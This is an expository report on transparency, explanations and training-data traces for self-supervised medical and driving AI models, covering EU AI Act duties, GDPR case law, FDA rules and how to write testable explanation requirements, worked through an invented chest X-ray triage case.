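# Explanations and training-data traces for self-supervised models in safety-critical use

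## Self-supervised models and the people who need to understand them

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on a task that developers construct from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden part. Nobody has to label examples first, so one training run can use hundreds of thousands of X-rays or a large share of the public web. The result is a general-purpose pretrained model that developers then adapt to particular jobs. Regulators and researchers often call it a foundation model. According to the review *Foundation models for radiology*, the pretraining of foundation models usually relies on self-supervision, so the two terms overlap but are not interchangeable.

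Pretrained models are now used in products whose errors can hurt people, such as medical devices and driverless cars. People who buy, use or inspect these products have good reason to ask why a product gave a certain output and which training data influenced it. Training without labels makes both questions harder to answer, and the difficulty starts with the training task.

### Training without labels

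Take a chest X-ray and cut two crops from it, one covering most of the chest and the other a piece of the left lung. Two neural networks of the same design each process one crop. The first, the student, has to produce the same output as the second, the teacher, although they received different parts of the picture. Each output is a set of probabilities over many categories, which have no names and mean nothing when training begins. If the teacher gives category *k* the probability $p_k$ and the student gives it $q_k$, the training program computes the mismatch

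$$L=-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

and adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make *L* a little smaller. The teacher's weights follow as a running average of the student's. Extra corrections keep the pair from settling on one output for every image. At no point does anyone tell either network what a lung is. The two crops come from one film, and that is all the supervision there is.

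RAD-DINO, a public encoder for chest X-rays, was trained this way. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that its training set had about 840,000 X-rays and describes a second training task, in which the student has to fill in masked parts of the image.

With text, the hidden part is the next word. Given "the surgeon placed a drain in the left", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the correct answer is the word that follows in the document, "chest". The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.22 for a probability of 0.8. Training on this one task over an enormous corpus produces fluent text generation, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes in its history of the GPT models.

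Developers train a model to match crops because they want its representation, the list of numbers by which the pretrained model describes an input. Hardly anyone needs the matching itself. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) presents a radiology reporting system whose encoder divides a 518-by-518-pixel film into 1,369 small squares and returns a list of numbers for each.

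A downstream model works from those numbers. In the simplest version the developer freezes the encoder and adds a classifier that computes

$$s=\sigma(w\cdot z+b)$$

where *z* is the representation, *w* holds one learned weight per number in it, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Only *w* and *b* need labelled examples. At the other extreme the developer fine-tunes everything. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) did this with general image encoders of about 86 million weights that nobody had retrained on X-rays. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, treat the choice as a continuous spectrum: the heavier the adaptation, the less of the original model remains. The position on that spectrum matters for anyone checking a product. A frozen encoder is still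 the thing its maker documented and tested. After full fine-tuning, the maker's documents describe an ancestor.

### Products in use

The clearest example is an Apple Watch feature that warns wearers of possible high blood pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, cleared it in September 2025. In the clearance file (FDA, 2025), Apple says it trained a deep-learning model by self-supervision on unlabelled sensor data from over 86,000 people. It developed a linear model on top of this using data from over 9,800 people who also measured their blood pressure at home.

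Apple (2025) describes how its hypertension detector works in a validation paper. About every two hours, the watch takes a 60-second optical reading of blood volume under the skin. The pretrained extractor turns the reading into features, and linear models turn the features into a risk score. The software then averages the scores over 30 days and compares the average with a threshold. Among 1,863 people with enough usable data, the detector notified 41.2% of those with hypertension and did not notify 92.3% of those without it. Apple planned to offer it in 150 countries and regions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Watch Hypertension Detector Coming Next Week After FDA Nod* (2025).

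Similar hospital products exist, but their makers disclose less about the training. Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells software that flags urgent CT scans. In January 2026 the FDA cleared one of its tools for eleven findings in the trunk, from appendicitis to pelvic fracture, and the file lists the algorithm as fine-tuned from a foundation model (FDA, 2026). In the device description, Aidoc mentions training on labelled images. It describes the self-supervised stage on its blog, in *How the CARE™ Foundation Model Will Redefine Clinical AI*, as the reason the base model does not need every pixel annotated. Both accounts can be true, since they concern different stages, but a buyer who read only the device description would not learn about the self-supervised stage.

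Clearance summaries commonly seem to omit that a device uses a foundation model. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, found only two summaries that used the words "foundation model" by May 2026, both for Aidoc tools. The consultancy counted fourteen devices that use or build on such architectures, but it inferred eight of them from sources such as press releases and research papers, so the total is tentative and may be incomplete. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reported that the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that incorporate foundation models.

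It is less clear how much driving models learn without human labels. Waymo, the robotaxi company, puts a single Waymo Foundation Model at the centre of its strategy in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the model's main parts: an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model for driving, and a decoder that produces driving actions and predictions about other road users. Waymo's cars had covered more than 170 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025. The best indication of how much training runs without human labels comes from EMMA, a Waymo research model. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2025), a conference organiser, the training target at each moment of a recorded drive is where the car went next, so nobody has to draw an ideal path.

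### The running case

The example used from here on, including its figures, is invented. A hospital buys a chest X-ray triage tool whose parts come from two companies. The encoder company pretrained an image encoder on 800,000 unlabelled chest X-rays and licenses it to other firms. The triage company froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on 12,000 films that radiologists had labelled for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. For each new film, the encoder returns 768 numbers and the classifier turns them into a score between 0 and 1. Films that score 0.70 or more go to the top of the reading list, and a radiologist on the night shift works down that list.

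The triage company is the provider because it places the system on the market, and the hospital is the deployer because it uses the system. The encoder company did most of the training but has no contract with the hospital and may not know the hospital exists. Similar arrangements are forming in practice. Innolitics notes that DeepHealth, a radiology software company, has announced a partnership to build fine-tuned models on a base model from another firm, HOPPR.

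### Why such models are hard to account for

In ordinary supervised training, the labels at least define the model's task, but self-supervised training has no such labels. Apple's extractor was trained without any blood-pressure data, and the encoder in the X-ray case without any mention of pneumothorax. The encoder learns whatever features help it match two crops of the same film, which can include the exposure settings or the make of the machine as readily as the edge of a lung. The 12,000 labels added later mark which films show a pneumothorax, but not which part of the representation the classifier should use. The classifier can therefore be right for a bad reason, for instance because it detects the chest drain of a patient who has already been treated. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect. Supervised models have the same weakness, but a developer who builds a classifier on someone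 else's pretrained encoder also inherits the features that could mislead it.

Reading the training data is not a practical remedy. A single reader viewing one film a minute for eight hours a day would need 1,750 working days, or about seven years, to get through 840,000 films, and text corpora are far larger. Large datasets can also lack variety. Baxter and Germani report that, in their experience, most foundation models for medical imaging are pretrained by a single centre on a single dataset.

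The representation is not much help to a human reader either. The triage company's classifier has only 769 learned numbers, which would fit on a page, but 768 of them are weights on quantities that training found and nobody named or defined. Baxter and Germani give three further reasons why foundation models are hard to explain: they are large and deep, standard explanation methods are awkward to apply to them, and information is lacking on how uncertain their weights are. Size is the weakest of these reasons in the X-ray case, because RAD-DINO has 87 million weights, which is small by current standards, and ordinary attribution software runs on it without trouble. It is harder to tell whether the resulting picture is faithful, meaning that it matches what drove the output.

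Niu and Wu (2026) warn that defects or biases in a foundation model might spread to everything built on it. This could affect several Aidoc products. A second tool, which the FDA cleared in early 2026, covers four more findings. Both tools, and the earlier aortic dissection tool to which Aidoc compares them, have modules fine-tuned from a locked foundation model. Together, these tools cover sixteen findings. Aidoc describes one generic model for each type of scan and part of the body, so the three products may not share identical weights, and nothing in the files suggests an actual flaw. But if they do share a base, a blind spot in it could appear in all three, and a hospital that bought a second product to check the first would get a less independent check than it expected.

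The hospital is also poorly placed to find out, because it has neither the encoder's weights nor the films used to train it. The triage company may have only the weights. Aidoc's triage software, for example, is designed to run on a cloud server and returns flags with small unannotated preview images. A deployer in that position can test the product from outside and ask for documents, but it must rely on the contract or the law to get anything more.

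### Four things called transparency

Sellers and regulators use "transparency" to mean at least four different things, and a product can do well on one while providing none of the others.

| Kind | What it contains | In the X-ray case (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What the companies write about purpose, data, tests and limits | A sheet stating that all 12,000 labelled films came from adults |
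| Logs | An automatic record of what the system received, did and returned | Film 4471, 02:14, encoder version 2.1, score 0.31, no flag |
| Explanations of outputs | Why the model gave this output, addressed to a particular reader | A heat map of the areas that raised the score |
| Traces to training data | How much each training example contributed to this output | The twenty labelled films that did most to lower the score |

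Terms such as "traceability" can hide these differences. ArteraAI Breast, which the FDA (2026) cleared in May 2026, uses image features from self-supervised learning to estimate the risk that a breast cancer will spread, based on scanned tissue slides. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product, a patient identifier provides "end-to-end traceability". The identifier links a slide to a patient and a report, which is good record-keeping, but it doesn't trace the score to the training examples that shaped it.

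People can also mistake marks on an image for an explanation. qXR-Detect, a chest X-ray aid from Qure.ai that the FDA (2026) cleared in January 2026, highlights suspicious regions and sorts them into six categories. These highlights are the product's findings, and they don't show why the model found those regions suspicious.

Researchers mostly work on the last two rows of the table, explanations and traces. Yang and colleagues divide the study of explainability into methods that score parts of the input, methods that look for knowledge inside the model, and methods that examine the role of training samples. The first two yield explanations and the third yields traces. Engineers and quality managers produce the documentation and logs, and they need no theory of the model to do so. When a log entry is missing, the reason is usually cost or neglect.

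### Four readers

The radiologist has seconds to decide whether to believe a flag on a film, which is too little time to consult a forty-page data sheet. She also needs some warning of when the tool tends to miss findings, because an unflagged film gives her nothing to check. Some other products have more than one user. With ArteraAI Breast, a pathologist checks the slide and releases the report, and a treating clinician then interprets a score, a risk group and the rates of cancer spread observed in the validation study.

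In the X-ray case, the affected person is the patient whose X-ray was left waiting to be read. They want to know whether software played a part, what it concluded, and how to challenge the result. Most patients have never heard of an encoder, so an explanation in terms of features wouldn't help them even if it were accurate. With the Apple Watch, the affected person is also the user, who receives the notification with no clinician to interpret it.

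An auditor reviews the tool before release, with weeks to do it and no particular patient in mind, and needs to know whether it works for reasons that will still hold in this hospital. Documentation helps with this. The FDA summary for ArteraAI Breast tabulates the six studies used to train and calibrate the model. An auditor can see from it that race is unknown for every patient in three of the studies, and that the largest contributed only biopsies, although the product reads surgical specimens. Neither fact proves a defect, but each gives the auditor a reason to run a test. Apple's paper tabulates age, sex, race and skin tone for the people in its labelled sets, but not for the people whose data was used to pretrain the extractor. The auditor of the X-ray tool should expect the same gap, with thorough records for the 12,000 labelled films and a paragraph for the 800,000 used in pretraining.

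The investigator arrives after a failure. Suppose film 4471 did show a pneumothorax, and the patient waited four hours. The investigator needs to know what the system did that night, why it scored the film at 0.31, and whether it would do so again. The log records what the system did. An explanation of the output may help show why it gave that score, and a trace might show that the training films with the lowest influence scores were mislabeled. All of this depends on being able to run the film through the same software. If the encoder company has since replaced version 2.1 and nobody kept a copy, the investigator can study the new encoder's score for film 4471 but not the original score that led to the delay.

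## What the law and sector regulators require

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed transparency duties that apply to products like the X-ray tool. It became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, and they would require the triage company to document much of what the hospital and its investigator want to know. Most of these high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028, and the company would have to provide the fullest documents to regulators, not to the hospital.

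### Which products are high-risk, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. This usually includes diagnostic software, because EU medical device law requires such an assessment for most of it. Article 6(2) covers systems whose use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that a provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. The provider must document that judgement before sale and register the system.

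The European Union postponed both sets of duties with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for Annex III uses, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, the two presidents signed on 8 July, and the regulation has been in force since 27 July.

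If a provider sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, the high-risk rules don't apply to later units of the same model until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore launch a product in July 2028, leave the design unchanged, and keep selling it to private hospitals without taking on these duties. Replacing the encoder would probably count as a significant change, so a company that improves its product may have to comply sooner than one that doesn't.

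### Who owes what to whom

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Art. 11, Annex IV) | Provider | National authorities and assessment bodies |
| Logging (Arts. 12, 19 and 26) | Provider builds it in; provider and deployer keep the logs they control | Authorities on request |
| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Provider | Deployer |
| Human oversight (Arts. 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it; deployer appoints the people | The people who oversee the system |
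| Help with components (Art. 25(4)) | Component supplier, under a written agreement | Provider |
| General-purpose model documentation (Art. 53, Annexes XI and XII) | Model provider | AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers |
| Explanation of a decision (Art. 86) | Deployer | Affected person |

The provider must write the technical documentation before sale, keep it up to date and hold it for authorities for ten years. Under Annex IV, it must cover any pretrained systems from third parties and how the provider used, integrated or modified them. The triage company would therefore have to mention its encoder, a detail some clearance summaries seem to omit. The annex also requires datasheets on where the training data came from, how the developer selected them and, for supervised learning, how people labelled them. This requirement is not limited to labelled data, so the file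 in the X-ray case should cover the 800,000 pretraining films as well as the 12,000 labelled ones, although the triage company can only record what the encoder company tells it about the pretraining films.

A notified body, the independent organisation that assesses a product before sale, has a right to see this file, but the hospital does not. Under Annex VII, the notified body can also have full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant. If every other reasonable check has failed, it can ask for the trained model, including its parameters. Article 43 extends these powers to medical devices. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the documentation, and notified bodies must accept it.

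The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives purposes for logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the product after sale, but prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Everyone else has to decide what to record. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If a patient first learns of a missed finding a year later, logs kept only for six months may already have been deleted.

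Article 13 is the part of the Act the hospital would use most. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and foreseeable risks. These requirements apply without qualification and cover the warning about missed findings that the night-shift radiologist needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable". The same qualifier applies to information that helps deployers interpret the output.

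A provider will read "where applicable" to mean "if the product has such a function". The phrase's context supports this reading, because it appears in a list of what a manual must describe, and a manual cannot describe a feature that does not exist. A stricter reader can point to the first paragraph of the same article, which requires, without that qualifier, that the system be designed to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The triage company could argue that it can meet this duty without explaining any individual score, by publishing how often films with a score of 0.70 or more showed a pneumothorax and how many pneumothorax cases scored below 0.70.

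Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people overseeing the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, to interpret its output, to disregard it and to stop the system. The hospital must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to do this. The article's wording on interpretation, "the interpretation tools and methods available", leaves the provider free to argue that none were available. When a triage tool fails to flag a film, the radiologist has no flag to override. Regular checks of low-scoring films would be better oversight for such misses than a stop button.

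### What the makers of components owe

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of a model or component for it, such as the encoder company, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

The Article 25 duty does not apply to suppliers who release components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Omnibus added fines for breaches of the duty, capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and mid-sized companies. But the fines cover "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not mention component suppliers. A company that sells only an encoder might therefore escape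 the fine, while its customer, the provider, might not. The Omnibus also postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25.

Article 53 is stricter. It has applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under Annex XI, the maker of a general-purpose model must document for the AI Office and national authorities the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method and computing power used, as well as the type and origin of the training data and the number of data points. Companies that build on the model get the shorter set of information in Annex XII, which includes the type and origin of the data but not the number of data points, the reasons for design choices or the methods for detecting bias. The maker must also publish a summary of the training content.

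An X-ray encoder probably falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The Act defines these as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under a rough test the Commission proposed in guidelines from July 2025, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An encoder that turns an X-ray into 768 numbers generates none of these. Its maker would therefore have to give business customers only the information specified in their contract, rather than the standard set of facts required from a chatbot's maker.

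### The right to an explanation

Only Article 86 deals with the person affected by a decision. That person can ask the deployer for an explanation if the deployer's decision was based on a high-risk system's output, affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they can get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer has to explain the decision and the model's part in it, but nothing more about the model.

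The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers the uses in Annex III except those in point 2, critical infrastructure. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products. A European bank that used AI to reject a loan would have to give the applicant an explanation, but a clinic that used a product like ArteraAI Breast to help choose a cancer treatment would not have to give one to the patient, who has more at stake. Even for Annex III uses, the article does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right.

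It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. The *Article 86* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. This matches the Act's text, because the article is in Chapter IX, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III. But the right applies only where a high-risk system is involved, and Article 6, which defines such systems, is in the postponed part. A deployer could also invoke the exemption for products already on sale. Someone who claims an explanation in December 2026 should expect both arguments.

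Data protection law may give a firmer basis. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither an algorithm nor a full description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data about her would have led to a different result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection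 authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking.

The ruling applies only where no human really makes the decision. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, however, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right when a lender draws strongly on it. A hospital therefore cannot assume that having a doctor somewhere in the process takes it outside the rule.

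### Standards are still missing

The Act is written in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Without such a standard, the provider must describe its own solutions in the technical documentation and defend them.

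No such standard existed for transparency by mid-2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed the European standards on logging, transparency and human oversight as still in development. CEN and CENELEC's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), went out for comment in May. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the draft's international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final draft stage.

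The only major AI Act standard to pass was CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), on quality management. National members had approved it by June, but a catalogue entry still marked it "Not Harmonized" under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished standard to decide whether to cite it.

CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards bodies, decided to save time by letting these standards skip the final formal vote if the comment round goes well. In that case, comments from the round go into the next edition. A provider that adopts the first edition should therefore expect a second one fairly soon, possibly with changes that critics had already asked for.

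Two international documents are available in the meantime. ISO/IEC 12792:2025 provides a taxonomy of transparency information, and ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 describes aims and approaches for explainability. Parties to a contract can use them as a shared vocabulary, but following them creates no legal presumption.

### Machines, aircraft, vehicles and US devices

The Omnibus took machinery out of the group of products that must meet the Act's high-risk rules directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on documentation, logs, information and oversight. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an industrial robot will therefore have much the same transparency duties, but under machinery law.

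Medical devices stay in the directly regulated group, but the duties that apply to them may shrink. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law, or other product law in that group, already gives equal protection. It can then limit the matching parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include requirements for documentation, logging, instructions and oversight, as well as the duties of suppliers. Anyone writing a long-term contract for a medical product should name the information they need instead of referring to an article that may not apply.

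Aviation was already in the indirect group. The Act already required the Commission to take its high-risk requirements "into account" when writing certain aviation rules, and the Omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. The wording is looser than that for machinery, and the duty gives an airline or a passenger no claim against a manufacturer.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its explainability objectives in a concept paper, the second issue of which dates from March 2024. EASA defines explainability as the ability to give a human understandable, reliable and relevant information on "how an AI/ML application produces its results", with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes the pilot or controller, who needs this information during the task, from the engineers, certifiers and accident investigators who need it before or afterwards.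 An applicant has to identify these people, establish what each needs and choose methods to match. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for AI trustworthiness rules. The concept paper is guidance until such rules bind, but it comes closer than any other text here to requiring explanations as a design feature.

Vehicle rules rely more on records and safety evidence. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The car must record when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. The manufacturer must also explain the system's functions and control strategies to the approval authority's assessors. These rules don't require the manufacturer to show why a neural network made a particular error, such as mistaking a trailer for a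 bridge. Negotiators aimed to put a wider UN regulation on automated driving, centred on a documented safety case, to a vote in June 2026, and manufacturers should work from its current text.

The US medical device regulation closest to the X-ray case is 21 CFR 892.2080, which covers radiological triage software. The manufacturer must give the FDA a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs, major components and limitations, and report how it performed in tests. The labelling must describe situations in which the device may fail. The regulation does not require that the FDA or the radiologist be given a reason for each flag.

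FDA guidance is broader but not binding. Principles that the agency issued with its Canadian and British counterparts in June 2024 define transparency as communicating information about a device's use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers consider a model card, a short standard summary of a model, its data and its limits. Under US law, software can be exempt from device regulation if it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, so the exemption gives makers of products like the X-ray tool no incentive to provide explanations.

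### Whether anyone must explain the model's inner workings

None of these texts appears to require an account of how a network's internal parts produced a particular output. The European Commission acknowledges on its *AI Act* overview page that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so a law requiring that explanation would have banned most of the products it was meant to regulate. The qualifiers "where applicable" in the AI Act and "when available" in the FDA's principles avoid that result.

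Some passages come close to requiring providers to interpret a model's weights. Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system's "general logic", what it is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". If "parameters" means learned weights, the provider would need to explain what they contribute, which nobody can usefully do for 87 million of them. The phrase more plausibly means the main settings and inputs, since it appears among design choices that a person made. A notified body's right to obtain the parameters lets it run its own tests on the model, but does not require the provider to interpret the weights.

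Stricter readings start from the purpose of an explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people "effectively challenge" decisions. A bare statement that software contributed to a refusal would fail that test, because it gives the person nothing to dispute. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles made a similar argument about the GDPR in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017). Other legal scholars had denied that the regulation contained such a right at all, but the 2025 ruling largely supported Selbst and Powles.

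Even so, a person can challenge a decision without knowing anything about a network's layers. A rejected borrower, for example, can show that her income was entered wrongly. The stricter reading is more persuasive on accuracy. The Court referred to the principles "actually applied", so a plausible account that does not match what produced the result should not satisfy it. If a company presents a heat map as the reason for a score and the map turns out to be unfaithful, the company could be in a weaker position than one that offers no heat map.

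The required level of explanation may also rise, because under Article 8 providers must meet the high-risk requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If reliable ways of explaining image encoders become common, providers will find it harder to argue that explanation was not applicable to their products.

### The duties in the X-ray case

In December 2026 the hospital cannot yet enforce any of the Act's high-risk duties against the triage company. Medical device law already requires instructions, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, but the hospital depends on its contract for anything more. It should ask now for the information that Article 13 requires and for the parts of Annex IV that describe the encoder and its training data, because the Act will never entitle it to the Annex IV material. It should also ask when the company sold the first unit.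 If that was before August 2028, the duties may not apply until the design changes, or until August 2030 if the tool is intended for public authorities and the hospital is one.

The triage company needs its own agreement with the encoder company. The agreement should at least cover a description of the 800,000 films, known weaknesses, access for testing, notice of new versions and the preservation of old ones. The encoder is probably not a general-purpose model, so Annex XII would not require the encoder company to provide any of this.

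Once the rules apply, the hospital must also follow the instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs. If the delay over film 4471 seriously harmed the patient, that is a serious incident, and the hospital must immediately inform first the triage company and then the authorities. If the hospital lowered the 0.70 threshold on its own, in a way that the original assessment did not foresee and that affected compliance, it could legally become the provider and take on the triage company's obligations.

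Whether the patient has a right under Article 86 depends on whether the tool counts as one of the "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" listed in Annex III. The company could say that its tool sorts films, not patients. The patient could answer that the order of the films decided who got treatment first. The patient's argument is stronger if the films come from the emergency department. If it succeeds, the earlier date of December 2027 should also apply to the tool. The patient would still have to show that leaving the film in the ordinary queue was a decision by the hospital.

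A GDPR claim would face less difficulty on that last point, because the software's score determined where film 4471 went in the queue and no person chose its place. A court would have to accept that a four-hour wait was a significant enough effect. That seems arguable for a collapsed lung, though the facts are very different from those of the credit cases that the Court has decided.

If either claim succeeded, the hospital could probably give most of the answer from its records. The software scored the film at 0.31, films below 0.70 stay in the normal order, and a radiologist read this one four hours later. That would tell the patient what role the software played, but under the GDPR they could also ask what about the film led to the low score. The Court suggested describing how different data would have changed the result. This suits a credit applicant, whose data are items such as income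 and debts, but an X-ray consists of pixels, and the hospital would need a tested method of explanation to say which pixel differences would have mattered.

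## Writing transparency requirements that can be tested

The law does not yet entitle the hospital to a tested method of explanation, so the hospital has to require one in its contract with the triage company. A clause that says only "the system shall be explainable" is too weak. The company could satisfy it immediately, because ordinary software can lay a heat map over any film, and the hospital could not use the clause to reject a map that is wrong.

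Researchers do not agree on what the clause means either. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four engineering definitions of an explanation. Some require an explanation to make a group of people understand something, while another requires only that it contribute to understanding. Their own definition requires a representative reader, a subject, a context and a goal. If a contract leaves out the reader or the goal, a tester has nothing to measure.

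Breaking the law into smaller checks makes it easier to test, but the checks can still be too vague. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) turned the Act's duties into controls, which examine procedures and documents, and tests, which measure behaviour. For explainability, an assessor verifies that the system uses a recognised technique to give understandable explanations and checks whether its visual tools highlight relevant regions. Neither check specifies how often the highlighting must be right or who decides what is relevant, so two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

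### What a testable requirement contains

A requirement can be tested once it specifies the reader, the question, the decision that depends on the answer, the evidence that counts, the pass mark, and what happens on failure.

How useful an explanation is depends on who reads it. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, Ward distinguishes developers, who mostly need to understand the whole model, from end users, who need to understand individual decisions. People affected by those decisions have other needs. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that technical explanations of credit decisions often give applicants nothing to act on, and that lenders should also have to justify the decision legally. For example, telling a 55-year-old that the bank would have approved a 50-year-old doesn't help her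 get the loan, though it might support a discrimination claim.

"Why did film 4471 score 0.31?" can call for several kinds of explanation. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish between explaining which inputs a model used, how it used them, and how training produced the model. A heat map shows only which inputs the model used. They also distinguish justifying one decision from teaching someone how the system behaves in general, such as how far an input would have to change to change the answer.

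A hospital can keep its contract short by naming the decision that each transparency requirement is meant to inform. For example, the night-shift radiologist decides which film to open next, and the auditor decides whether the tool goes live. If no possible explanation or training-data trace would change the decision, the hospital should drop the requirement.

Sheh and Monteath point out that a user may be unable to tell whether an explanation comes from the model's own decision process or was made up by another program to fit the output. They want the first kind for investigations and legal compliance. For everyday user experience they accept the second, and even suggest that a plausible explanation may serve better than a true one. That may be fine when a service robot explains why it took a longer route through a building, but a radiologist is also a user, and a plausible but false reason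 could lead her to leave a sick patient waiting. The hospital should therefore accept only tests on the model itself as evidence, not users' reports that an explanation seemed sensible.

For the pass mark, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a formula that also suits heat maps. An explanation implies a prediction about what will happen if someone changes the input or the model's internal state. The tester makes the change and checks whether

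$$|\Delta-\hat{\Delta}|\le\xi$$

where Δ is the change in the output, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change that the explanation predicted, and ξ is a tolerance fixed beforehand. Suppose a heat map implies that covering the top of the left lung will cut a score of 0.82 by 0.40, but the score falls by only 0.08. The error is 0.32, so the map fails if the tolerance is 0.10.

Madsen and colleagues add that the model must have been trained on inputs changed in this way. Otherwise its output may show only how it handles unfamiliar inputs. An encoder such as RAD-DINO, which learned to fill in masked parts of X-ray films, meets this condition, but a classifier trained only on whole films does not.

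A pass mark also needs a sample size. A contract that demands "90% accuracy" without setting the number of films lets the company test only ten. If a map passes on 54 of 60 films, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. With 540 passes out of 600, the lower limit is about 87%.

The consequence of failing a test should fit the decision the test informs. If the test informs whether to launch the tool, failing it should delay the launch. If it informs whether radiologists should see heat maps, failing it should mean turning off the maps and leaving the rest of the tool running.

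### Whether to demand explanations at all

Before drafting these requirements, the hospital has to choose what kind of assurance it wants. It can insist on a model that is interpretable by design, accept an opaque model with explanations added afterwards, or ask only for proof that the tool performs well.

Ethicists disagree about whether software that supports medical decisions must be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviewed 44 papers on such software. Seventeen argued that it must be explainable, and 27 argued against a general requirement, some of them saying that it depends on the context. Only three explicitly demanded models that are interpretable by design. These counts don't measure how good the arguments are.

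### Models that are interpretable by design

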